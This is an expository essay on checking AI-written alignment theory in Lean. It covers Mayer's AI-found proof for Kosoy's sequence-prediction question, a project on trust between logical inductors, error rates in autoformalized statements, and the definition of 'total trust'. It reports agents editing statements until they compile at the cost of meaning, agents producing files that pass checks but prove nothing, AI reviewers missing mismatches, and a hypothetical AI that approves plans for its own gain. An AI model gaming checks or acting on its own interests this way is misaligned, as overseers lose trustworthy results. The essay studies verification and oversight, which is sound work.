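The field's broadest questions are even further from being theorems. *Agent foundations*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, calls them "fundamental confusions". They include how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, and how it can reason without knowing everything that follows from its beliefs. Logical induction was an attempt to turn the second question into mathematics.

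The first question doesn't arise for the FairBot results, because FairBot's world contains only its opponent, whose complete source code it receives as input, and there are just two possible actions. This simplicity is much of the reason the formalization succeeded. A theorem about an agent that has to form its own incomplete picture of a larger world would need a definition of a good enough picture, and the people who want the theorem do not yet agree on one.

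## Two cases of AI-written theory checked in Lean in 2026

In 2026, two projects used AI to work on questions in alignment theory and Lean to check the proofs. In the first, AI systems answered a mathematical question that a researcher had already published. In the second, two people used AI to develop a theory of when humans can trust an AI. The people in one project read far more of what Lean had accepted than the people in the other.

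### Two ways to describe a sequence

A sequence predictor reads symbols one at a time and guesses each one before seeing it. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, looks for predictors that run fast, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and are almost always right in the long run on many kinds of patterned sequences. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal, eventually predicts any sequence as well as any computable method does, but no computer can run it. Language models predict text very well, but few limits on their mistakes have been proven. A serious criticism of agent foundations is that its theory is far from any practical algorithm, and a fast predictor with a proven guarantee would partly answer that criticism.

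Kosoy measures how patterned a sequence is by the size of its shortest description in a restricted language. The number of mistakes a predictor makes should be at most that size times a factor that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the sequence's length. A more expressive language gives more sequences a short description, but makes a predictor that meets this bound harder to find.

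One of her languages builds sequences by interleaving pieces, taking one symbol from each in turn. Interleaving abcd with itself gives aabbccdd. A description can use the same piece many times, but building that piece counts only once toward the description's length, so short descriptions can produce very long sequences. Interleaving ab with itself gives aabb, interleaving that with itself gives aaaabbbb, and after 19 doublings the sequence has more than a million symbols.

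In another language, a description lists some letters and fills in the rest with copying rules. Each rule copies letters from regularly spaced positions to later regularly spaced positions. For example, a description of aabbccdd could list the letters at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 and use one rule to copy each of them to the next position. A description's size is the number of listed letters plus the number of rules, so this one has size five.

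Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, gives a reasonably fast predictor for the copying language. The number of mistakes it makes is at most proportional to the copying size times the logarithm of the sequence's length. Nobody knows a comparable predictor for interleaving. If every sequence with a short interleaving description also had an only slightly longer copying description, the predictor for copying would work for both. Kosoy therefore asked how much larger the copying size can be than the interleaving size. She proved that for a sequence of n letters, it is at most 2(∛(2n) + 1) times as large, which is a factor of about 254 for a million letters. She left open whether a factor that grows like n to the power 1/3 is necessary.

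### The answer

Matthias Mayer's *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, a November 2026 paper from the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), proves that a polylogarithmic factor is not always enough. It shows that a factor of 2n^(1/4), about 63 for a million letters, is always enough. It also proves that no exponent below 1/4 would work, because at every large enough length some sequence of 0s and 1s needs more.

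The loss arises because rules can only copy from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose an interleaving description uses the same piece twice, with letter t of the piece at position 4t in one appearance and at position 2t + 1 in the other. Letter 0 lands at positions 0 and 1, so the widely spaced appearance comes first. Letter 1 lands at positions 4 and 3, and letter 2 at 8 and 5, so from letter 1 on, the closely spaced appearance comes first. One rule has to copy letter 0 from the widely spaced appearance to the closely spaced one, and a second rule has to copy the remaining letters the other way. If a piece appears hundreds of times with different spacings, the order of the appearances can change repeatedly, and each change may require more rules.

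These changes can happen only near the start of a piece. Suppose letter t is at position st + i in one appearance and at rt + j in another, where s > r, j < r and i is at least 0. If the widely spaced appearance comes first, then st + i < rt + j, so (s − r)t < j − i ≤ j < r. Since s − r is at least 1, t < r, and therefore t² ≤ rt ≤ st + i. Because st + i is a position in the sequence, it is less than n, so t < √n.

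Mayer's upper bound handles the start of each piece letter by letter and the rest in longer stretches. The switching point depends on a number μ, and the total loss is roughly proportional to μ + √n/μ. For a million letters, √n is 1,000, so μ = 10 and μ = 100 both give 110, while μ = 32 gives about 63. The loss is smallest at μ = n^(1/4), which gives the new exponent.

To show that the exponent can't be lower, the paper constructs sequences in which many pieces each appear H times, and the appearances take turns at coming first. The pieces contain random bits, so a rule could copy many new bits at once only if a long run of random bits matched by chance. The copying description therefore needs almost H times as many rules and letters as the interleaving description has parts. The construction uses about H⁴ letters, which gives a loss of about n^(1/4). This result is about very long sequences,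 and the exact lower bound includes a correction that could be large at practical lengths.

The result rules out using the copying size to get the guarantee Kosoy wanted for her predictor on interleaving. The predictor may still make fewer mistakes than its guarantee allows, and a different predictor may achieve the guarantee she wanted. Kosoy's predictor may also satisfy a weaker guarantee. In the sequences that Mayer constructs, the interleaving size is about n^(1/2) and the copying size is about n^(3/4), which is the interleaving size to the power 1.5. Nobody knows whether some fixed power of the interleaving size bounds the copying size for every sequence. If one does, the number of mistakes Kosoy's predictor makes has a limit that depends only on that power of the interleaving size and the logarithm of the sequence's length.

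The paper also shows a much larger gap between the two languages in the other direction. Some sequence of length one million has a copying description of size 40 or less but no interleaving description of size 1,500 or less.

### How Mayer and the AI systems divided the work

Mayer designed a workflow in which AI agents found the proofs, wrote the Lean code, drafted the text and reviewed each other's work. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which he used through OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Codex found the first proof that the loss can grow like a power of n, with exponent 1/6, and the first upper bound with exponent 1/4, up to a logarithmic factor. Claude Opus found the first lower bound with a matching exponent, and later the simpler arguments that appear in the paper. Mayer started, stopped and redirected the rounds of research. He asked for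 a better exponent, simpler proofs and a different construction for the lower bound, and he chose which proofs to publish.

Claude agents also wrote the formalization. Using only the three standard axioms, Lean has checked every numbered definition, statement and proof step in the paper's own argument, except for some comparisons with other compression methods that depend on published results the project didn't formalize. The Lean files also leave out Kosoy's theorem about the mistakes of her predictor. They therefore establish how the two description sizes are related, but the consequence for prediction still depends on her written proof.

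The formal statements also had to match the text, and Codex checked this for the whole formalization. Claude had written the code, so using a model from a different company was better than asking Claude to check itself, although the two models may still miss some of the same mismatches. Mayer then checked the main Lean definitions himself, along with the formal versions of the upper bound, the lower bound and the conclusion that 1/4 is optimal.

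For example, Kosoy describes the positions 7, 10 and 13 by a step of 3, a remainder of 1 and a counter that runs from 2 to 4 (3·2 + 1 = 7, 3·3 + 1 = 10, 3·4 + 1 = 13). Mayer describes them by a start of 7, a step of 3 and a length of 3. The two definitions cover the same progressions because dividing any start by the step gives the counter's first value and the remainder. A careful reader can confirm this in a few minutes because Kosoy's definition is available for comparison.

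The workflow's rules required the other company's model to review each AI system's work blind, with a one-in-ten chance of an additional independent audit. Codex also audited the complete paper four times. Three audits found errors that the routine AI reviews had apparently missed, which the agents corrected and checked again, and the fourth found a minor issue. Mayer doesn't describe the errors or say whether Lean had already accepted the affected arguments. Errors in the prose would show that a formal proof doesn't guarantee the text around it, while errors in proofs that Lean had not yet checked would probably have been exposed by formalizing those proofs.

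Mayer read all of the main text, read the appendices for their overall arguments, and checked some arguments in detail. He found at least one gap himself, a missing converse in the treatment of a restricted class of interleaving descriptions. This is much less work than checking every line of a proof with dozens of lemmas, but much more than reading three theorem statements.

The account of the workflow is Mayer's own. Kosoy, who asked the question, is the research lead at CORAL, the laboratory that answered it. She is well placed to notice if the theorem misses what she asked, but she is not an outside referee.

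### A theory of trust between logical inductors

The second project has no published question to answer in this sense. *What comes with cheap math?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about two months of work by its author and Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors, the subject Demski studies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a logical inductor sets a daily price for each sentence of arithmetic, as if the sentence were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor's price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" comes close to 0.10 for large n.

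Logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs more than their current ones. The project examines Demski's question of when an inductor representing human progress can justifiably trust one representing AI. The answer would help predict when self-improving AI systems are likely to go well or badly for people. It could also help with the problem that people have to give AI systems feedback on what is right while being unsure themselves.

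The researchers adapted their definition of trust from earlier work on when to defer to someone else's probabilities, then used it to judge specific proposals for making an AI trustworthy. Berns focused on showing that proposals fail, while the post's author focused on showing that some succeed. They talked weekly and exchanged the full records of their conversations with AI, so each could ask for summaries of whatever interested him in the other's work.

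Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics, with an occasional second opinion from GPT-5.5. The author asked Claude to verify everything in Lean. When he wrote the post, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He had studied the English versions of the proofs as he would an ordinary paper, and had asked the AI whether the Lean code really proved what the English version claimed. Several times these conversations exposed big gaps between the Lean code and the English version, and he assumes more remain.

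This is nearly the opposite of what Miranda recommends, which is to read the statements and leave the proofs to the machine. The author had a good reason to read the proofs in English, because he wanted to understand the theory and not only to know that it was correct. But until somebody reads the formal statements, the Lean check adds little. Suppose that an English theorem covers trust on every question, while the Lean version covers only a finite list of questions fixed in advance. Lean would accept the proof, and the AI's summary could describe both versions in the same words. If the author then asks the AI whether they match, he depends on it to notice a difference that it overlooked, or left out, when it wrote the code. He did find gaps by asking, so it is worthwhile, but it is unclear what share of the gaps this finds.

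He also lists problems that would remain even if every theorem said exactly what he meant:

- The theory relies on a simple account of decisions that gives a controversial answer in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box, with $1,000 in it, on the table. The agents in the theory take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside, and so they usually leave with $1,000.
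- It ignores updatelessness, the idea that an agent should sometimes follow the plan that looked best before it learned what it now knows.
- It ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. A forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails because of the forecast.
- It covers only outer alignment, which is about giving an AI the right goal. Whether training produces an AI that actually pursues the goal is a separate problem.

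### The work left after the proofs

*What comes with cheap math?* compares its author's position to technical debt, the future work programmers create for themselves when they take shortcuts. By the time he wrote the post, he had spent a couple of weeks going through the results slowly to understand them himself, but he still had to look for statement gaps, concept gaps and model gaps in theorems the AI had already produced.

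He can't say with confidence that AI made the research faster. It let him keep making progress in a way that earlier models had not, but it also shifted his attention from the mathematics to the intuitions behind it. This reminded a commenter of an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that his current papers would take five times as long without AI, but that he would not write them that way without it. Tao said AI would save him little time on a paper like those he wrote in 2020. It has sped up secondary tasks such as plots and literature searches, but he still works on the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

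The author released the unfinished work as a folder containing the AI conversations, summaries, meeting recordings and an incomplete draft. He warned readers to expect some low-quality AI text and invited them to continue the work. He wanted to publish a version he had written and checked himself, and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks. No finished version seems to have appeared.

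### Settled and unsettled definitions

The two projects differ in how much people checked, and also in what there was to check against.

| | Mayer's paper | The project in *What comes with cheap math?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the definitions | Kosoy's paper of July 2026 | Earlier work on deference, adapted during the project |
| Comparison of Lean with the text | A second company's model, and Mayer for the main definitions and three results | Mostly conversations with the AI |
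| What a person had read | The main text, the arguments in the appendices, and the main Lean statements | English versions of the proofs |
| Known problems | Errors in three of four full audits, since corrected | Several big gaps, with more expected |

Most of the differences in how the two projects were checked would be easy to remove. The trust project's author could read the main Lean statements, as Mayer did, and have a second model compare the rest with the English text. That would probably find many of the remaining mismatches with modest effort. He would still have to decide whether his definitions describe trust.

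Mayer didn't face that problem because his question came with its definitions. If an AI agent had made the proof easier by changing what counts as interleaving, a reader could have discovered it by looking at Kosoy's paper. In the trust project, the proposals for making an AI trustworthy were still open to revision. A change to one of them might be the improvement the researchers were looking for, or it might avoid a difficulty that the theorem was supposed to address. Comparing two texts isn't enough to tell which, because that requires an opinion about what the theory should achieve.

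Kosoy introduced the copying language because an earlier measure depended on an arbitrary choice of number base. She modelled it on LZ77, a standard compression method that replaces repeated stretches of text with references to earlier occurrences. Mayer notes that a closer counterpart to LZ77 would allow only rules that run to the end of the sequence. His theorem helps in judging these choices because it shows that even the more permissive rules can't replace interleaving without a substantial loss. In a third paper, from September 2026, Kosoy had already described a narrower kind of interleaving that does have an efficient predictor.

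This supports the view that theorems help researchers choose between concepts, and AI systems found this theorem for a question open for only about four months. But Kosoy had already turned a broad aim, efficient prediction with guarantees, into two exact measures and a question about the ratio between them. She described the question as "purely combinatorial", meaning the AI agents could answer it without any view on what makes a good predictor. The trust project has no such question yet, and its researchers have to work out what they want from a definition of trust while the AI is proving theorems about it.

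## How often a formal statement misses what its author meant

When the intended meaning is already clear, as it was for Kosoy's question, people can count how often formal statements depart from it. Researchers have done this for hundreds of textbook theorems and have started looking for such departures in new research. The rate depends heavily on which AI system wrote the statements.

### Textbook theorems

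*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement. It asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis into Lean, without proving them. The main system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could look up names in Mathlib, request a draft from a specialized translation model and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled.

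Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded each compiling statement from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. A statement passed if both gave it at least 9, and 131 did. Three human reviewers, working blind, examined the 67 that failed and judged 54 of them unfaithful by majority vote. At least 27% of the compiling statements were therefore unfaithful. The true figure is probably nearer 30%, because an expert who checked 70 of the 131 passing statements rejected 3.

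One of the errors is easy to overlook. The textbook states that a non-empty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent wrote the same conditions in Lean, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. The formal statement is false because it omits the textbook's assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The AI judges gave it 6 and 10, and the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

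Lean's error messages were the agent's most useful tool, but they also led to most of its unfaithful statements. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. An agent that edits a statement until the errors disappear may change what it means. When the agent had error messages and finished within two steps, 83% of its statements passed, compared with 11.5% when it took 19 steps or more. Harder statements probably need more steps anyway, but a long run is an easy-to-check sign that a statement may be unfaithful.

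Zhang and colleagues also tested Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| System | Statements that compiled | Unfaithful | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 | At least 54 | Three people, reading those that the AI judges rejected |
| Aristotle, on a random sample of 60 | 53 | 6 | Three people, reading all of them |
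| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | At least 1 | AI reviewers, reading those that GPT-5.2 rejected |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218 | At least 3 | AI reviewers, reading those that GPT-5.2 rejected |

The two newest models had no tools and only one attempt at each statement. GPT-5.2, the only judge for this part, rejected 54 of their translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections and attributed only 4 to the translation and the rest to mistakes by the judge, false or ambiguous textbook statements, or both.

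This is a large improvement, but its size is uncertain. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and the two reviewers had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in the older agent's statements. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Nobody reviewed the 378 statements that GPT-5.2 had passed. If 3 in 70 of those were wrong, as with the older agent, the overall error rate for the two models would be about 5%.

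As an author writes fewer unfaithful statements, a larger share of a judge's rejections are wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly passes 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so most rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so a person has to read 108 statements to find 9 unfaithful ones.

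### Graduate textbooks and research problems

Formal statements of more advanced mathematics are harder to write and to judge. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks. To test AI judges, Patel and colleagues built a smaller set, MA-Align, of 200 formalizations that compile, each labelled as aligned with the textbook or misaligned. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the formalizations. Patel and colleagues don't say who labelled them. They chose the items to balance the two labels, so the set measures how well judges detect errors but not how common errors are.

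The best judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the labels on 86% of definitions and 80% of theorem statements and similar items. The labels were roughly balanced, so guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-5.2's instructions included examples from the same collection, which probably helped. CriticLean, a family of models trained for this task, did worse on the new set. Its larger version scored 86% on an earlier benchmark but 75% on the graduate-level statements. A judge that is wrong about one statement in five can help a reader choose which statements to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to settle whether a statement means what its author intended.

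For research-level statements, *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ShadowBench, a benchmark of 178 examples. The best agent wrote a statement that compiled for 61.8% of the examples, but one that matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%, so more than four out of five compiling statements were wrong. It is unclear how much better the newest models would do.

People make these mistakes too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in two published benchmarks of formal statements used to test AI systems. Other researchers corrected 118 human mistakes among the 371 problems in ProofNet, or 31.8%. PutnamBench, which has 672 Lean statements of competition problems, needed at least 58 corrections. People had good reason to make these benchmarks accurate and still made errors, so formal statements need checking even when a person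 writes them.

In 2025 Boris Alexeev reported many wrong statements he had found while formalizing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), some mixed up variables or boundary cases, some left out assumptions that mathematicians would take for granted, and some restated a problem in a way that changed it. A small change at a boundary can make a hard problem trivial. For instance, Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has solutions for every n if a can be zero.

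### The proofs that OpenAI released

*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins an independent review of the formal statements in OpenAI's October release. The researchers selected 201 main theorems from 173 Lean projects and had an AI reviewer compare each with an informal description of the result. They have not published an error rate, and the AI's judgements are provisional until people have checked them. Most of the descriptions come from comments in the Lean code, which the researchers have not compared with the papers. The closest figure to an error rate for this release is still Buzzard's count of about 38 projects out of 290 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem.

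Shen and colleagues describe one mismatch in detail. A paper claims that there is a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, with certain unusual properties. The main theorem in Lean is this:

```lean
theorem main : MainStatement
```

A reader has to look up `MainStatement`, which asserts that a `FiniteComplex` with certain properties exists. The definition of `FiniteComplex` contains a list of faces and a number n, which is the number of corners, not the dimension. A face can be a solid tetrahedron or something of higher dimension, and none of the other conditions restricts the dimension. Lean has therefore checked only that such a complex exists in some dimension, which is a weaker theorem than the intended one.

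OpenAI had disclosed this in its notes on the project. But when GPT-6 Astra reviewed the formalization with access to all the files, it concentrated on details of the proof and reported that the formal theorem matched the paper. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an AI reviewer can miss a mismatch even when it has everything it needs to find it.

### Ways to find a mismatch

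Researchers use several indirect methods to compare a formal statement with the original. The statement about matrices is a good test of these methods because it looks right.

**Translation back into prose.** One AI system translates the Lean code into English without seeing the original statement, and a person or another AI system compares the two. The method works well when the error is visible in the code. Yanahama and Sannai describe an AI that tries to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" but forgets to specify the type of number. Lean assumes natural numbers, where division drops the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. A literal translation would expose this. For the matrices, however, the translation would probably be "a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity", which matches the textbook. The comparison would miss the error because it is in Mathlib's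 definition of "inverse", which doesn't appear in the translation.

One way to check a formalization is to prove it equivalent to another. Two people or AI systems formalize the same sentence separately, and a prover tries to derive each version from the other. If it succeeds, any error must be in both versions. But any two true statements imply each other, so a prover with unlimited reasoning could show that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem by proving both. The prover may therefore use only simple steps, such as rearranging an expression.

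Min and colleagues report that BEq+, a checker of this kind, was right 98.0% of the time when it certified two statements as equivalent, but recognized only 48.3% of the pairs that really were equivalent. A failure to certify a pair is therefore weak evidence that the statements differ. Zhang and colleagues used a similar checker on 183 pairs of statements that the AI judges had passed, and it certified 113 and left 70 undecided. Certification can also mislead. BEq+ can prove that n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n are equivalent because both are easy to prove, although one is about multiplication and the other about addition. And if both authors used Mathlib's inverse for the matrices, the checker could certify that their statements agree even though both are wrong.

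Comparing definitions avoids part of this difficulty. Two definitions of trust are equivalent if they apply to exactly the same pairs of forecasters. Because this must hold for every pair, two unrelated facts both being true isn't enough to prove it, and the prover can use any valid argument. But two AI systems could still leave out the same condition from their definitions.

One way to check a formal statement or definition is to list simple facts that should follow from it and have a prover try to derive them. This catches the error about matrices if someone thinks to try the set that contains only the zero matrix, because the statement then implies that the zero matrix is the identity. It would also have caught the clearest error that the reviewers found in Claude Opus 5.5's statements, which was in a formula for the number of commutative groups of a given size. Because of how Lean filled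 in an unstated detail, Opus's version always counted one group. There are two such groups of size 4, so testing that size would have exposed the mistake. In OpenAI's project, a natural test is to prove that no face of the complex has more than three corners. A prover could not derive this from the conditions in the theorem.

This method depends on which tests somebody chooses, so a definition can pass all of them and still be wrong about a case nobody considered. An AI system that writes both the definition and the tests may overlook the same case in both.

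**Examples that meet the hypotheses.** An author can show that a theorem isn't vacuous by constructing an object that satisfies all the hypotheses and having Lean check it. This rules out the worst failures, including theorems about primes that equal 4. It doesn't catch the error in the matrix example, because the set of all invertible matrices satisfies both the hypotheses and the conclusion. The error there is that the hypotheses also allow an object they should have excluded, so it helps to add an example that the hypotheses rule out, as Ondras did for oracles.

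**Tracing definitions.** A theorem's meaning depends on the definitions in its statement, on the definitions inside those, and so on, but not on the lemmas in its proof. Lean Atlas and LeanTrace (built by Shen and colleagues) ignore the proofs and trace every definition the statement uses back to Mathlib. For the two-dimensional complex, LeanTrace reduced 4,550 declarations in 417 files to 24, and the missing condition was easy to find among them.

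Yanahama and Sannai show that if all the definitions on such a list are right, and Mathlib's are too, then the theorem has its intended meaning. But the tools only list what a person should check, and they treat Mathlib as correct. The formal statement about matrices uses no definitions outside Mathlib, so the list would contain only the theorem itself. Mathlib's inverse differs from the textbook's, though it isn't wrong, and neither tool expands Mathlib's definitions.

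### Why a theory is harder than a theorem

Most of the measured rates are for single statements that use existing definitions. Min and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of the work in a real project, which has to build a whole theory before anyone can state its main theorem. Their example is a formal version of Euclid's geometry, which starts with points, lines, relations such as being on the same side of a line, and the axioms that govern them. Angles and triangles come next, followed by notation and basic lemmas. An author can state Pythagoras's theorem only after all of this is written. The best AI method they found correctly formalized 71.4% of the top-level theorem statements, but people had already written everything those statements depended on. They knew of no method that tried to produce that underlying theory.

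Errors accumulate in a theory because later definitions use earlier ones, and a theorem late in the theory may depend on all of them. Suppose a theory has 20 definitions and each has a 3 in 70 chance of being wrong, the rate at which the judges passed unfaithful statements for the GPT-5.2 agent. If the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one definition is wrong. At a rate of 1% per definition, the chance is still 18%.

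Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern in MathAtlas. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the definitions and CriticLean judged them, 58.5% of those that compiled were faithful in the best configuration. On about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, the figure was 17.8%. The best system got 27.9% of definitions right when Mathlib already contained the concept and 16.8% when it didn't. Current frontier models are stronger, but their training data probably also includes Mathlib, and it won't include a theory that nobody has written yet.

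Specialized models can depend on Mathlib even more. Min and colleagues cite a model that was trained to write Lean statements but got none right on a geometry benchmark outside Mathlib, while the general model it was trained from got 20.6% right. Jana and colleagues mention an expert review that praised the local proof repairs in Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem but criticized its definitions and the connections between parts of the library. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of another system in which Mathlib lacked the necessary theory, and the AI agents produced files that passed every structural check but proved nothing of mathematical interest.

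The standard of comparison is less clear for a theory than for a single theorem. Min and colleagues give the example of an integral that equals ¼. Formal statements that the integral is positive and that ¼ is positive are equivalent for anyone who can do the calculation, but most people would say the second leaves out the point. For one theorem, a reader can settle whether the point is missing by looking at the text. In a theory with hundreds of definitions, authors make many such choices, and each may be reasonable even if the whole no longer resembles the original.

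### Whether people have time to check

Projects tend to report how long the whole formalization took, not how long people spent checking the statements. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which a mathematician guided an AI system for ten days to formalize a result in mathematical physics, but the ten days included the proofs. An estimate of the checking time therefore has to start from the number of declarations a person would need to read.

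In the OpenAI release, a typical theorem depends on 17 declarations outside Mathlib. Half of the theorems depend on between 7 and 38, and the largest depends on 1,041. If a specialist who reads Lean needs five minutes per declaration, the typical theorem would take about an hour and a half, the largest 87 hours, and all 201 together about 730 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person. The real total could be lower, since some theorems share definitions and many declarations are routine, or much higher, since an unfamiliar definition may take longer than five minutes to understand. Still, 730 hours is feasible for a small team and far less work than reading the proofs.

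How much work tracing saves depends on the type of project. Yanahama and Sannai tested their tool on six projects. In three that consist mostly of proofs, it removed 94% to 99% of the declarations on average. For the main theorem in a project on Brownian motion, it left 14 of 227 declarations. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, it removed only 27%. A new theory of agents could resemble either kind. Reading the ten new definitions in the library on open-source games might take an hour or two, but reading several hundred interdependent definitions would take weeks.

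One reviewer may not be enough. On Aristotle's statements, pairs of human reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time. Checks in Lean later showed that at least three statements across the whole study were unfaithful even though a majority of reviewers had approved them. Having three reviewers check each of the OpenAI theorems would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

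Checking that formal statements mean what was intended is harder when they are produced quickly. The AI agents in *From Agents to Axioms* added about one change an hour to their library for two and a half days. The project's checks covered whether the code compiled, whether proofs were complete and which axioms they used. If a person had also spent half an hour reviewing the meaning of each change, the review would have taken most of a working week.

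Statements also need checking again when their definitions change. In Lea, the software from Patel and colleagues, only a person can mark a result as audited, and the mark disappears if anyone changes the statement, the Lean code or a project file that it imports. That is the right rule, but it creates a lot of work during research. If 50 audited theorems depend on a definition of trust, revising it cancels all 50 audits. On the third view, that formalizing helps people find better concepts, such revisions will be common. It would make sense to check only a few central statements while the definitions are changing, and do the full audit once they are stable.

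People have time to do their share of the work under Miranda's division of labour if a theory has a few dozen definitions that they already understand. When a theory is large and changes every day, they will need AI systems to do much of the checking.

### AI reviewers that share the author's mistakes

There is good evidence that AI reviewers are about as reliable as individual human reviewers on textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, working together, with the three human reviewers on 69 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Where two of the people agreed, the AI review matched them 84% to 91% of the time, compared with 77% to 84% for the third person. AI reviewers are also cheap enough to recheck everything after each change.

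Model reviewers may miss the same errors that the author missed, in which case adding a second reviewer raises confidence without catching those errors. Even models from different companies, like those Mayer used, have learned from much of the same text. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 98.7% of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 had passed, so requiring a second judge removed only 17. Most of the statements were probably faithful, so the agreement isn't alarming in itself.

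False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for new theories too. GPT-5.2 tended to reject correct statements written in an unusual way. It gave grades of 10 and 2 to two correct statements that were essentially identical, and it gave different grades to the statements in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. A new theory has no usual way of writing its statements. People would have to investigate the rejections and might start to ignore them.

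A better use of AI reviewers is to ask them for something Lean can check. For the statement about matrices, a reviewer could look for a set that meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity, instead of grading the statement. Once it proposes the set containing only the zero matrix, Lean can confirm the counterexample, however unreliable the model that found it. A person can then consider that short example without having to trust a grade. If the reviewer finds no counterexample, that is only weak evidence that the statement is right.

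## Whether a definition captures a concept that nobody has settled

The set containing only the zero matrix exposed a bad formal statement because readers of the textbook agree on what an inverse is. A specialist can tell whether a formal definition of "inverse" or "prime" is right. There is no such agreement about "agent", "corrigible" or "trustworthy". Some people would call a thermostat a very simple agent, and others would not. An accountant who is honest only because auditors check her work may count as trustworthy, or merely as well supervised. People who know all the facts about both cases can still disagree, but a formal definition has to classify each one.

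Mathematicians face a milder version of this problem in any new subject. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that the most important work in understanding a mathematical structure is very often finding the right definitions, not proving things. They quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who wrote that mathematicians are more troubled by being unsure what an author wants to say than by being unsure whether it is correct. Manin thought that errors are fairly easy to find once the definitions are strict. Lean requires strict definitions, but a strict definition of trust may still describe something other than trust.

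### A condition for trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) give a precise account of when to defer to an expert, which may be a person or something impersonal, such as a body of evidence. On their account, you defer to an expert if you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own, whatever decision you face. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The project on trust between logical inductors took its criterion of trustworthiness from this work.

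Dorst and colleagues proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Let X be any quantity whose value you don't know, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a bet. Write E for your own estimate (your average over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities). Total trust requires, for every X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

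In words, if you learned only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate would then be at least t too.

Suppose an AI system examines plans, and you think any given plan is safe with probability 0.5. Approving a safe plan scores 1, approving an unsafe one scores −2, and rejecting a plan scores 0. Without advice, approving a plan has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so you reject every plan and score 0.

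The AI reports a 0.8 probability that the plan is safe half the time, and a 0.2 probability the other half. It is calibrated, so 80% of the plans it rates at 0.8 are safe, and 20% of those it rates at 0.2 are safe. To check the condition, let X be 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it is not. If you learn that the AI's estimate of X is at least 0.6, it must be 0.8, so your own estimate of X rises to 0.8, which is more than 0.6. If you learn that the AI's estimate is at least 0.1, you have learned nothing, and your estimate stays at 0.5, which is more than 0.1. The condition also holds for the other thresholds the AI's estimate can reach and for the other quantities in the example, including the payoff.

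| AI's report | Value of approving | Best choice by that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | Approve |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 | Reject |

If you follow the reports, you approve half the plans and gain an average of 0.4 from each approved plan, or 0.2 per plan overall. As the theorem guarantees, that is better than the 0 you get by never approving.

### When the AI acts on its own interests

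Now suppose the AI makes the decision itself and gains something whenever a plan goes ahead. It approves every plan, and your average result is −0.5. Its estimates are still 0.8 for half the plans and 0.2 for the others, and they are as accurate as before, so you still totally trust it by the definition.

The theorem still holds because it covers decisions that combine the expert's probabilities with your payoffs, and the AI that approves everything uses its own payoffs. But most people told they could "totally trust" an AI would expect that they could safely let it decide, and the theorem doesn't support that.

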